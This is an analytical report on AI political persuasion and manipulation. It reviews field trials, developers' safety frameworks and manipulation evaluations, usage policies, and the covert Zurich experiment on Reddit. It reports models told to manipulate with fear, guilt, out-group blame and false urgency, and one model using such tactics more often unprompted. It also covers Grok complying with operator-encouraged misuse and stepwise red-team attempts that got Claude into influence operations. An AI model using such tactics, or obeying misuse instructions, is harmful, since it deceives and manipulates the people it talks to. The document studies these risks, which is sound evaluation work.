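The trials measured one conversation at a time, but people who use a chatbot every day may have hundreds with it. According to *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), researchers and political commentators have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure and accumulate over several.

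Suppose that someone has a persuasive conversation on the same subject every month, and that 40% of any effect survives from one month to the next, which is about what the levers study found for the first month. If the effects add up in full, the person's opinion right after each conversation approaches

12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points

above where it would otherwise have been. If each conversation only restores the first shift, the figure stays at 12.9. In either case the person would still be several points away from their original view just before the next conversation, compared with less than two points in the follow-up to the trials. People may also get bored or become suspicious, and then later conversations would do less than the first.

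The evidence from advertising favours the sceptics. In a field experiment that Simon and Altay describe, Aggarwal and co-authors showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months and found minimal effects. However, adverts can't answer objections, and voters can ignore them more easily than a conversation they started.

People tend to believe claims they have heard before, but Simon and Altay cite research in which this tendency disappeared when people distrusted the source. Repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. A party's chatbot could therefore become less persuasive each time an opponent talks to it, while an assistant that person trusts could become more persuasive. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but add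 that maintaining a long relationship with each voter would also cost more.

### Cheaper reach, close races and hidden effects

AI might also raise the number of people reached. In Chen and colleagues' unpaid advertising test, each conversation cost $3.63 in adverts and about five cents for the model, so cheaper models alone won't greatly expand the audience. But AI agents that run social media accounts could find an audience without buying adverts, as some covert operators have tried to do.

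Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to respond with stricter checks on who is behind an account, which would make reach expensive again.

Small effects can matter in close races. Suppose a campaign texts 300,000 voters in a district and gets Vector's response rate. It would have about 3,500 conversations. If one in 25 people changed their stated vote, as in the voter experiment, that would be about 140 people. Each vote that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so the campaign could gain up to 280 votes on its opponent. Local elections are sometimes decided by fewer votes than that, but most congressional races are not. The gain would shrink if the conversations took place weeks before the vote, and it might disappear if the opponent bought the same service.

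Chatbots could also get supporters to act instead of converting opponents, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with petitions, so a campaign could do better by texting its own supporters. But clicking through to a petition during a chat takes less effort than voting weeks later.

Finally, AI persuasion may have effects that nobody can see. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026), an opinion article, argues that journalists and the public can expose a misleading political advert but cannot see a private conversation with a chatbot. A lack of scandals is therefore not proof of safety, but this privacy is not evidence of manipulation either. A large effect on opinions or sales would show up in polls and company accounts even if nobody read the conversations. The article's claim that personalised AI content is 65% more persuasive than other messages is also hard to reconcile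 with the gain of less than half a point that the levers study found.

### Evidence from the field

At least two research teams have tested parts of this outside survey panels. Chen and colleagues used adverts to reach ordinary social media users and measured how many would talk, but not how far the conversations changed their views. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly had a model argue with users of a Reddit forum, and Linch reports that it changed minds more often than about 98% of human users did. But people go to that forum to have their views challenged, so the experiment, like the paid trials, avoided the problem of getting people's attention. The two studies therefore provide evidence on different factors in the product, and neither measured all of them together.

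The two sides would expect different results from the next few years of research and campaigning.

| What to watch | If the sceptics are right | If their critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to campaign texts | Stay near 1%, or fall as more campaigns use agents | Rise as agents get better at choosing whom to text and when |
| Trials with many conversations | Later conversations only restore the first shift | Effects add up, especially with a trusted assistant |
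| Regular users of different chatbots | Their views stay about as far apart as before | Their views drift towards their own chatbot's answers |
| Accounts run by AI agents | Few real followers, and most reach comes from existing outlets | Large real audiences at little cost |

An experiment that texts some voters and not others would test the whole product at once, but it would have to be enormous. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group is

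n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share of people who do something, such as vote, and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. If half of the people vote and the texts raise turnout by 0.15 percentage points, each group needs about 1.8 million people. That is close to the size of the advertising experiment with 754 adverts per person, which was just large enough to detect small effects on turnout.

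A texting company could learn more with far fewer people by randomising only the voters who reply. Half would talk to the persuasive agent, and the other half to one that only answers practical questions, such as where to vote. With 35,000 conversations, this design could detect a difference in turnout of about 1.5 percentage points, using American voter records to see who voted. Since the company already knows its reply rate, it could estimate the effect of the whole programme. The company would also find out whether its product works, and it may not want its clients to know.

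## How AI developers test for harmful manipulation

AI developers can run large trials more easily than a texting company can, because they have access to each model before anyone else. Several have also published a safety framework, a document that names dangerous capabilities and commits the company to act if one of its models develops them. They disagree about whether persuasion belongs in these frameworks. OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own in September 2025.

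### From a worry to a duty to act

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, staff first work out how a model could contribute to severe harm and how capable it would have to be to do so, which they call a critical capability level. They then design tests for that level and set an alert threshold that should warn them before a model reaches it.

If a new Gemini model passed the alert threshold for manipulation, DeepMind's staff would study how close it was to the critical level, with outside experts if they thought it necessary, and draw up a response plan. If they decided that the model had reached that level, they would have to add safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring accounts. They would also have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body would have to accept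 it before a public release. If they decided that the model was still far from the critical level, they could change the alert threshold and continue.

All of this depends on knowing which test results point to severe harm. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and had experts estimate what each step had cost the attackers, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It had no such cases for manipulation, so it started from the possible harms that El-Sayed and colleagues had described, and its own experts judged which areas of life were most at risk.

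### Why OpenAI took persuasion out

Developers' early tests used single messages, so they didn't measure the advantage that models have in conversation. In *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models*, which Anthropic published in April 2024, people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading a short argument by a person or a model. OpenAI's test used r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers later ran their secret experiment. OpenAI's models wrote replies to real posts, and people compared them with replies by human users.

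Until April 2025 persuasion was one of the risks that OpenAI rated, and it had said that it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
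- Nobody could cause the harm on the same scale, or as cheaply, with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm is immediate or beyond repair.

OpenAI judged that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself met these criteria but persuasion did not. It did not explain which criteria persuasion failed, though the third and fifth are the most likely. A chatbot's answers could contribute to thousands of deaths only through many other people's decisions, and opinions that change in one conversation mostly return to what they were. But an election result usually stands for years, even if voters later change their minds, so "beyond repair" could also be a reason to include persuasion.

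*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that, in place of persuasion tests, OpenAI would rely on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, on restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse. None of these would measure how persuasive a model is before its release. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws for tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

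*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, collected reactions to the update. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their rules just as their models came close to posing those risks.

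An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision. The researcher thought that terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion, and that it was hard to test for before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. The point about testing is stronger than the one about terms of service, which work only if the company notices a breach. OpenAI's own reports on influence operations describe networks that had been using ChatGPT for months.

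OpenAI brought manipulation back into its rules in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under a Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, and it sets a lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI therefore recognises the risk but has set no test result that would stop it from releasing a model. Boxenbaum and Jonsson might call this decoupling, although OpenAI is open about it.

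### DeepMind's manipulation threshold

In September 2025, DeepMind announced its threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its conversations, and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow. DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

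DeepMind also thinks that manipulation causes harm slowly and that society can defend itself, but it kept the risk in its framework and used these points to argue against expensive security. For a model at the manipulation threshold, it recommends protection against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals, but nothing more expensive. Theft matters because anyone who has the model's files can remove its safeguards.

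Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, added lower levels that trigger a proportionate response to significant but less than severe harm. DeepMind set these levels for weapons and for models that might evade human control, but not for manipulation. If a model talked many people into bad investments without causing severe harm, the framework would not require any action, though Google's other policies might still apply.

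In the blog post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI welcomes the lower levels but finds little outside accountability. DeepMind involves external experts only "as needed" and does not say who can block a release or what happens when its own teams disagree. The post covers the whole framework, but the objection matters more for manipulation, where so much depends on judgement.

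The two companies are also worried about somewhat different things. OpenAI's 2026 definition centres on influence operations and election interference, in which people use a model to produce material for others, while DeepMind's threshold concerns a person talking to the model. Monitoring accounts is a sensible way to catch an operator who orders 50 fake tweets at a time, but it reveals little about how much a chatbot can influence the person it is talking to. DeepMind's trials measure that influence, but they don't cover operators who use a model to produce material for others.

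### The nine studies

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report the most detailed tests any developer has published. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering three subjects with a separate study for each subject in each country.

In the policy studies, participants considered a proposal such as police use of live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between two fictional funds, one stable and one risky. In the health studies, they chose between two fictional food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects. The researchers then offered participants a chance to act on their choice, for example by signing a petition, staking a small bonus on their portfolio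 or giving up part of the bonus for a trial of the supplement.

A third of the participants talked to a Gemini model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive and was given no instruction to manipulate. The rest read flip cards that favoured one side. Most of the trials described earlier compare AI with a neutral chat, so these results are narrower, because they measure how much more effect a chatbot has than one-sided reading material.

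The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Subject and outcome | Flip cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratio, told to manipulate against flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
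| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |

An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. In the finance studies, 316 people who talked to the manipulative model strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. Among readers of the flip cards, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. The odds ratio, calculated from the unrounded odds, is 4.76.

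Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, so results on one subject cannot be assumed to hold for another. The conclusion is probably right, but the ranking depends partly on the flip cards. The manipulative model strengthened beliefs in 59% of cases in health and only 49% in finance. Its odds ratio is much higher in finance because the cards there, written as analysts' opinions, convinced few people, while the health cards, written as reviews by other users, convinced many. The flipped beliefs are better evidence for the ranking, since the model did best in finance on that measure even without comparison to the cards. The researchers acknowledge the problem with the cards. They also suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to the facts it had, and participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable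 on that subject.

Changes in behaviour were smaller. In finance, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative model staked their bonus on their portfolio, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In health, neither version of the model had a significant effect on what people did.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity separately by having a language model search Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and blaming an out-group. They included only the policy conversations because they had not checked the judging model's accuracy on the others. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. A campaign may therefore get some manipulation from a chatbot even if it gives the chatbot only a goal.

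In the policy studies, using these tactics more than three times as often made almost no difference to the outcome (56% against 55% of beliefs strengthened, and 49% against 46% flipped). Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are correlations, and a model may well appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. In some of the finance and health results, the instruction to manipulate made a significant difference, but the tactics were not counted there, so nobody can say whether they were the reason.

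Automated tests can't easily replace tests with human participants. When a second model played the participant, 64.5% of the tested model's replies used a manipulative tactic if it was instructed to manipulate, and 22.3% did if it wasn't. Both rates were more than double those with real people.

Results also differed between countries. Indian results differed significantly from British or American results in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American results differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to act on health and policy, for instance by giving up part of their bonus, even though fewer had strengthened their beliefs. Most of the trials this field relies on recruited only British or American participants.

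The researchers could not ethically expose people to severe harm, so participants risked a few pounds at most. King writes that DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video and AI agents. DeepMind has published the materials so that others can run the same studies.

### What DeepMind concluded about its own models

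The November 2025 launch report for Gemini 3 Pro relied on a smaller trial with 610 people in the United Kingdom. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed beliefs and behaviour more than flashcards did on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly from each other, and Google DeepMind reported that the results did not come near the alert threshold.

A trial of this size would detect only large differences between models. For each model, 421 people talked to a chatbot, which by the rule of thumb in the previous section is enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points. The measures of belief divide participants further by their starting view, so the smallest detectable difference on those measures is probably larger. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the newer model was no better at manipulating people.

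The report also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to. The increase did not count against the model because DeepMind mainly uses a model's success at changing people's minds to judge whether it has reached the threshold. El-Sayed and colleagues consider the process of manipulation harmful in itself, but a model could use manipulative tactics more often without coming any closer to DeepMind's threshold.

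Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card from February, reports a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and again places the model below the alert threshold. Neither document states the threshold. A month later, the nine studies reported an odds ratio of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro in finance. The two figures may come from different subject areas or countries. Because the threshold isn't public, outsiders can't tell whether 4.76 would have crossed it.

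### What other developers test

The thresholds in Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, cover weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not manipulation. Anthropic does assess manipulation under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with the Californian law. OpenAI has likewise included manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators but not in the safety framework it wrote for itself.

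xAI tests for manipulation with a game. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), one model has 15 turns to make another say a secret word without using the word itself, and loses if the other model guesses it. OpenAI devised the game, which is called MakeMeSay. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small older model, down from 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that it posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion. No human being takes part, and the skill involved has little to do with changing someone's mind about a policy. Even Grok 4, which won few games, had beaten a real campaign video in the trials by Chen and colleagues.

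A more worrying result in the same document is that Grok 4.20 went along with misuse in 32% of xAI's test scenarios when the operator's instructions encouraged it, twice the rate of Grok 4. xAI attributes the rise to the model getting better at following operators' instructions in general, and a contractor who sets up a fake persona controls those instructions.

Less is public about how Meta and the Chinese developers test for manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares eight companies and lists safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Meta and the Chinese companies seem to have released nothing like DeepMind's trials, though they may run tests without publishing them. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek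 had not signed the EU code as of January 2026, so they also have less legal reason to release such trials.

### Where the tests fall short

Each developer uses a different measure, so their results can't be compared. DeepMind reports odds ratios against flip cards, xAI reports games won, and academic trials report points on a scale. It is also unclear how any one company's results relate to the harm its framework is meant to prevent. OpenAI measures harm in deaths and dollars, and DeepMind refers to "severe scale", but neither has shown how many people's minds would have to be changed to cause that much harm. The GovAI post criticizes DeepMind for not explaining how severe harm differs from significant harm in practice, even for biological weapons, where the damage is easier to picture.

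Trials with people are slow. Google had already released Gemini 3.1 Pro when the full results for Gemini 3 Pro came out. DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on people before launch, but it measured petitions and donations, which match the outcomes in the policy studies. The finance task, which later produced the largest effects, probably played no part in the decision to release the model. OpenAI's framework cites the faster pace of releases as a reason to prefer automated tests, but these are the least convincing tests for persuasion.

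Developers may not test some updates at all. After a model's first release, DeepMind repeats the full assessment only if a later version is materially more capable, which it judges largely by size and general benchmarks. Developers who looked only at size or exam-style scores could miss a gain in persuasiveness like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o.

The trials also measure average effects on adults. Radsch was concerned about children and people who know little about AI. A developer could find a small average effect even if a minority of users were highly susceptible. Akbulut and colleagues list vulnerable people, companionship and romance among the subjects that still need study.

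Open-weight models are the hardest to check. OpenAI recommends that testers retrain a model before its developer releases the files, to see what others could turn it into. Once the files are public, no one has a duty to test the altered versions. Tests of Meta's original small Llama model, for example, would not have shown how persuasive it became with the reward model from the levers study. Monitoring, which OpenAI prefers to testing, doesn't cover these copies either.

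A carelessly released open model could also make it easier for more careful developers to justify releasing closed ones. When DeepMind decides whether a model that has reached a threshold is safe to release, it may consider what other public models can already do and how well protected they are. If an equally manipulative model with few safeguards were already available, DeepMind could reasonably argue that its own would add little risk.

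## How AI persuasion gains and loses acceptance

A developer that knows its model is persuasive still has to decide what customers may do with it. It sets those rules in a usage policy, which binds customers, while its safety framework covers the developer's own commitments. Companies date their usage policies and often archive them, so outsiders can see when a company changed its rules on a practice. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic moved from a ban on political persuasion to a ban on deceptive persuasion, while OpenAI kept its ban on most of the work that political campaigns would like to automate.

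### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from using its model, Claude, for political campaigning or lobbying. In June 2024, the company's *Usage Policy* (2024) extended the ban to every user and to the promotion of any political candidate, party, issue or position. Read literally, the 2024 policy would have barred a resident from using Claude to draft a letter asking the council to keep a library open.

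Anthropic narrowed the ban a year later. According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company had considered a broad ban appropriate while the risks to elections were unknown, but users complained that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 the rules prohibited political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters. A campaign could now have Claude write a leaflet, but still could not use it for "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", a rule quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026).

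That rule disappeared from the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the US midterms. Teknófilo's *Anthropic prohíbe tratar con crueldad a Claude* (2026) gives the company's reasons. The rule had also applied to non-profits that prepared voting information in several languages, and to election officials who wrote to voters about a fault in their ballot. These are good reasons to exempt such work, but neither example involves asking for a vote, and Anthropic could have kept the rule for messages that do. A campaign may now have Claude write a different argument for each voter on its list, as long as it doesn't deceive them or misuse their data.

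The same revision made the rules on deception more explicit. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had found state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Anthropic had already banned this, but the rules were scattered over several sections. The *Usage Policy* now gathers them in one section that applies to both politics and commerce. Users may not create fake personas, conceal who is paying for a message meant to influence public opinion, or spread content through outlets that only look independent. They also may not build tools for such campaigns or sell them as a service.

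The section also names a practice that the 2025 text did not mention, planting material that misrepresents its origin for search engines and AI systems to find. A consultancy could still use Claude to write hundreds of policy pages for a candidate's own website, but it would break the rule if it put the same pages on a dozen sites posing as unconnected sources. A seller who had Claude write a fake customer recommendation for Reddit would also break the rule.

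Anthropic loosened one rule as its emphasis shifted from whether anyone checked a text toward who is behind it. The old policy counted automatic publishing of news and media content as a high-risk use, which required human review and disclosure. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* reports that publishing is no longer on the high-risk list and that the company's announcement does not explain why.

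### OpenAI, Google and the open models

OpenAI narrowed its rules before Anthropic did. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a user recalls that early versions of the rules prohibited political work and gave fundraising emails as an example. In 2023 an OpenAI employee told the New York Times that campaigns could use its tools and that the company meant to stop only "scaled use". OpenAI then reworded its policy.

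OpenAI built its rules for the 2026 elections around scale. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows campaigns to use its models for internal memos, research, data analysis and help with a speech that a person will deliver. Campaigns may not use them to produce or adapt messages at scale, even if a human reviews each one. They also may not use them to decide which voter should get which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to the public. OpenAI says these limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that the company doesn't accept political adverts.

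| Use | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a candidate's speech | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Honest messages personalised from voter data | Banned | Banned | No specific ban | Banned |
| Public campaign chatbot that discloses it is an AI | Banned | Unclear | No specific ban | Banned |
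| Fake supporters | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The "unclear" entry reflects a clause in Anthropic's 2025 text against systematic vote solicitation that could undermine an election's integrity. It was hard to tell which chatbots the clause covered, and Anthropic has since removed it. Anthropic would probably accept the truthful but one-sided party chatbot today. OpenAI would probably reject it because the chatbot is automated, not because of what it leaves out.

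Google and Meta have been closer to Anthropic's present position. Google's general rules for its generative AI, as revised in December 2024, ban misleading claims about democratic processes but not campaigning. Meta's policy for its open-weight Llama 3.1 models bans disinformation, fake online engagement and passing off the output as human work. Meta can include these bans in a licence but has no way to monitor compliance. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which places no conditions on use.

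### Why the rules changed

Suchman's three kinds of legitimacy describe Anthropic's changes fairly well. In 2024 Anthropic banned a whole subject because it did not know the risks. Complaints from users then gave it a pragmatic reason to relent, since every ban loses an AI company business. In its section on deceptive campaigns, Anthropic makes a moral judgement about method instead of subject.

AI persuasion also shows early signs of cognitive legitimacy. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test in which Claude has to refuse 300 harmful requests and help with 300 legitimate ones, such as creating campaign content. Less than two years earlier, Anthropic's rules prohibited using Claude to create campaign content.

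DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures explain less. Anthropic and OpenAI ended up with similar rules on fake personas, but their rules on personalised messages and campaign chatbots diverged between 2024 and 2026. If uncertain companies imitate one another, those rules should have become similar too. Coercion doesn't explain the divergence either, because both companies face the same American and European governments. Anthropic listed regulatory developments among its general reasons for the 2025 update, but said it relaxed the political rules because of user feedback. The theory can fit either company's choice afterwards, but it would not have predicted which one would relax its rules.

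### Whether companies enforce their rules

A rule has little effect unless the model refuses or the company notices. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 its Opus 4.7 model responded appropriately to all 600 requests in the election test, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations, where the tester approached an influence operation step by step, the rates were 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times with Opus would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Monitoring might catch that person before the tenth attempt, but the test doesn't measure how often.

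Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

Refusals are less useful for enforcing OpenAI's rule on scale, because a model can't tell from one conversation whether it is talking to one voter or one of ten thousand. The commercial chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested almost never refused to argue for a side, and xAI's Grok 4.20 often went along with misuse that the operator's instructions encouraged. Enforcement therefore depends on OpenAI's account records, which can also be ambiguous. A campaign that uploads its voter file to look for trends is within the rules, but it breaks them if it uses the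 same file to choose who gets the message on hospitals.

The enforcement cases that Anthropic and OpenAI publish mostly concern covert operations, so they are weak evidence of how either company treats an ordinary campaign. Enforcement can also be slow. Anthropic banned the French advertising agency LKM only after its fake news sites had published thousands of articles. But the companies do close accounts, so their rules are not purely symbolic, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson call decoupling.

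Anthropic has since made it easier to suspend customers. Rijo compares the wording and finds that the company previously had to learn of a violation, but now needs only to suspect one. It can also issue a warning or limit access instead. The lower threshold should help against covert operators, who seldom leave proof. But an honest campaign suspended by mistake in the last week before a vote may not get its account back in time.

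### Professional codes

Professional bodies have mostly applied their existing rules on honesty to AI. In May 2023 the board of the American Association of Political Consultants condemned deceptive AI-generated content in campaigns as a violation of its code of ethics. The board was responding to deepfakes, and its statement doesn't settle whether a texting agent that introduces itself as an AI is acceptable, which people who sell political texting disagree about.

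The Public Relations Society of America asks its members to reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent. Its code lists letter-writing campaigns for undisclosed interests as an example of misconduct, so it already covered the practice that Anthropic's rule on hidden sponsorship forbids. But since 2000 the society has relied more on education than on enforcement, and firms can avoid the code by not joining.

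A model supplier can influence a vendor more than a profession does. Convos lets its clients decide whether to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, but Anthropic requires every public chatbot built on Claude to disclose this at the start of each session or in the interface. A vendor that doesn't comply risks losing access to Claude. This is what DiMaggio and Powell call coercive pressure. It also affects start-ups that belong to no association, though they can avoid it by switching to an open-weight model.

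### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

For about four months, University of Zurich researchers had AI-run accounts argue with users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, who did not know they were arguing with an AI. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users give to comments that have changed their view.

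The researchers compared a generic version, one that imitated the forum's style and one that used personal details. For the personalised version, another language model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The personalised version succeeded 18% of the time and the generic version 17%, against a human baseline of about 3%, so personal data again added almost nothing. These rates must come from a smaller set of comments or another way of counting, because 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is 7.7%. The results also come from a draft that the researchers never published.

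The accounts often used false identities, including a male survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, a doctor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had consented and donated their data, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers say they read every comment before posting it to check for harmful content, which means they approved the invented identities.

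The researchers said an ethics committee had approved the work. A university spokesperson told Engadget (*Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*) that the committee had advised the researchers to comply fully with the platform's rules, but that this advice was not legally binding. The forum banned bots and undisclosed AI, and the researchers told its moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data. The moderators also objected that the team had switched to personalised arguments without another ethics review.

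The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, called it psychological manipulation, and asked the university to block publication. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The university's committee formally warned the project leader but judged the harm minor and did not oppose publication. The researchers then decided not to publish. The committee also planned stricter reviews and more coordination with online communities before such experiments.

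Deephouse and colleagues point out that legitimacy has many sources. The researchers in this case had partial approval from their own institution but none from the community they studied, and the institution's approval did not protect them once the community objected. They defended their findings as useful because malicious actors could already do the same. That may be true, but on El-Sayed and colleagues' account, deception wrongs a person whatever good comes of it. The fake survivor would have been deceptive even if all its arguments were sound.

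The researchers could have kept much of the study's value without deceiving users. The moderators pointed to OpenAI's earlier tests, which used posts from the same forum without experimenting on its users. Those tests don't show how people respond in real forum discussions, but a disclosed experiment with the moderators' agreement might have. Disclosure could have reduced the persuasive effect, and that would have been worth knowing, since both Anthropic and emerging laws require disclosure.

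### How people judge AI outreach

The Reddit users were angry about being deceived, so their reaction is little evidence of what people think of a chatbot that openly identifies itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a person or a chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform people or change their minds. Participants then rated the idea on scales from 1 to 7.

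| Rating | Chatbot instead of a person (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | +0.02 / −0.03 (neither significant) | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 |
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Threatens freedom to form an opinion | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| Has a positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Will avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
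| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

People disliked the chatbot about as much as an open attempt to persuade them, but they apparently saw persuasion mainly as a threat to their freedom and the chatbot as improper. The chatbot increased agreement with the statement that this is not how campaigns should operate more than persuasion did. Half a point is about 0.4 standard deviations on the acceptability scale, a moderate effect from reading a short description.

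Their willingness to take part did not fall. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that it was already too low to fall much. This is not very convincing, because the average was between 3.5 and 4 on a scale that starts at 1, and persuasive intent did lower it in the UK. Some people may find a chatbot easier to talk to than a canvasser. In the UK, those who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to the AI, though the same pattern in the US fell just short of significance. The UK result fits an anecdotal claim by a co-founder of Convos that some voters reply more freely to a machine.

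A campaign that tracks only replies would therefore miss the damage to its reputation. Its texting agent might get as many replies as its volunteers, but lower the opinion that people who thought it improper had of the organisation. In Suchman's terms, the practice could earn pragmatic legitimacy from campaign managers but lack moral legitimacy among voters.

The new study found a penalty for the organisation responsible, whereas earlier experiments by Jungherr and co-authors on deceptive AI campaigning did not. This may be because people already have firm opinions about parties but knew nothing about this campaign except that it opposed their views. An advocacy group that few people have heard of may therefore risk more than a major party.

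Participants in the study only imagined the outreach, so their stated wish to avoid campaigns may not affect what they do. Every campaign also opposed their view on an issue they cared about deeply. Messages from their own side might bother them less, and campaigns often use agents to send such messages.

### Help for small campaigns and charities

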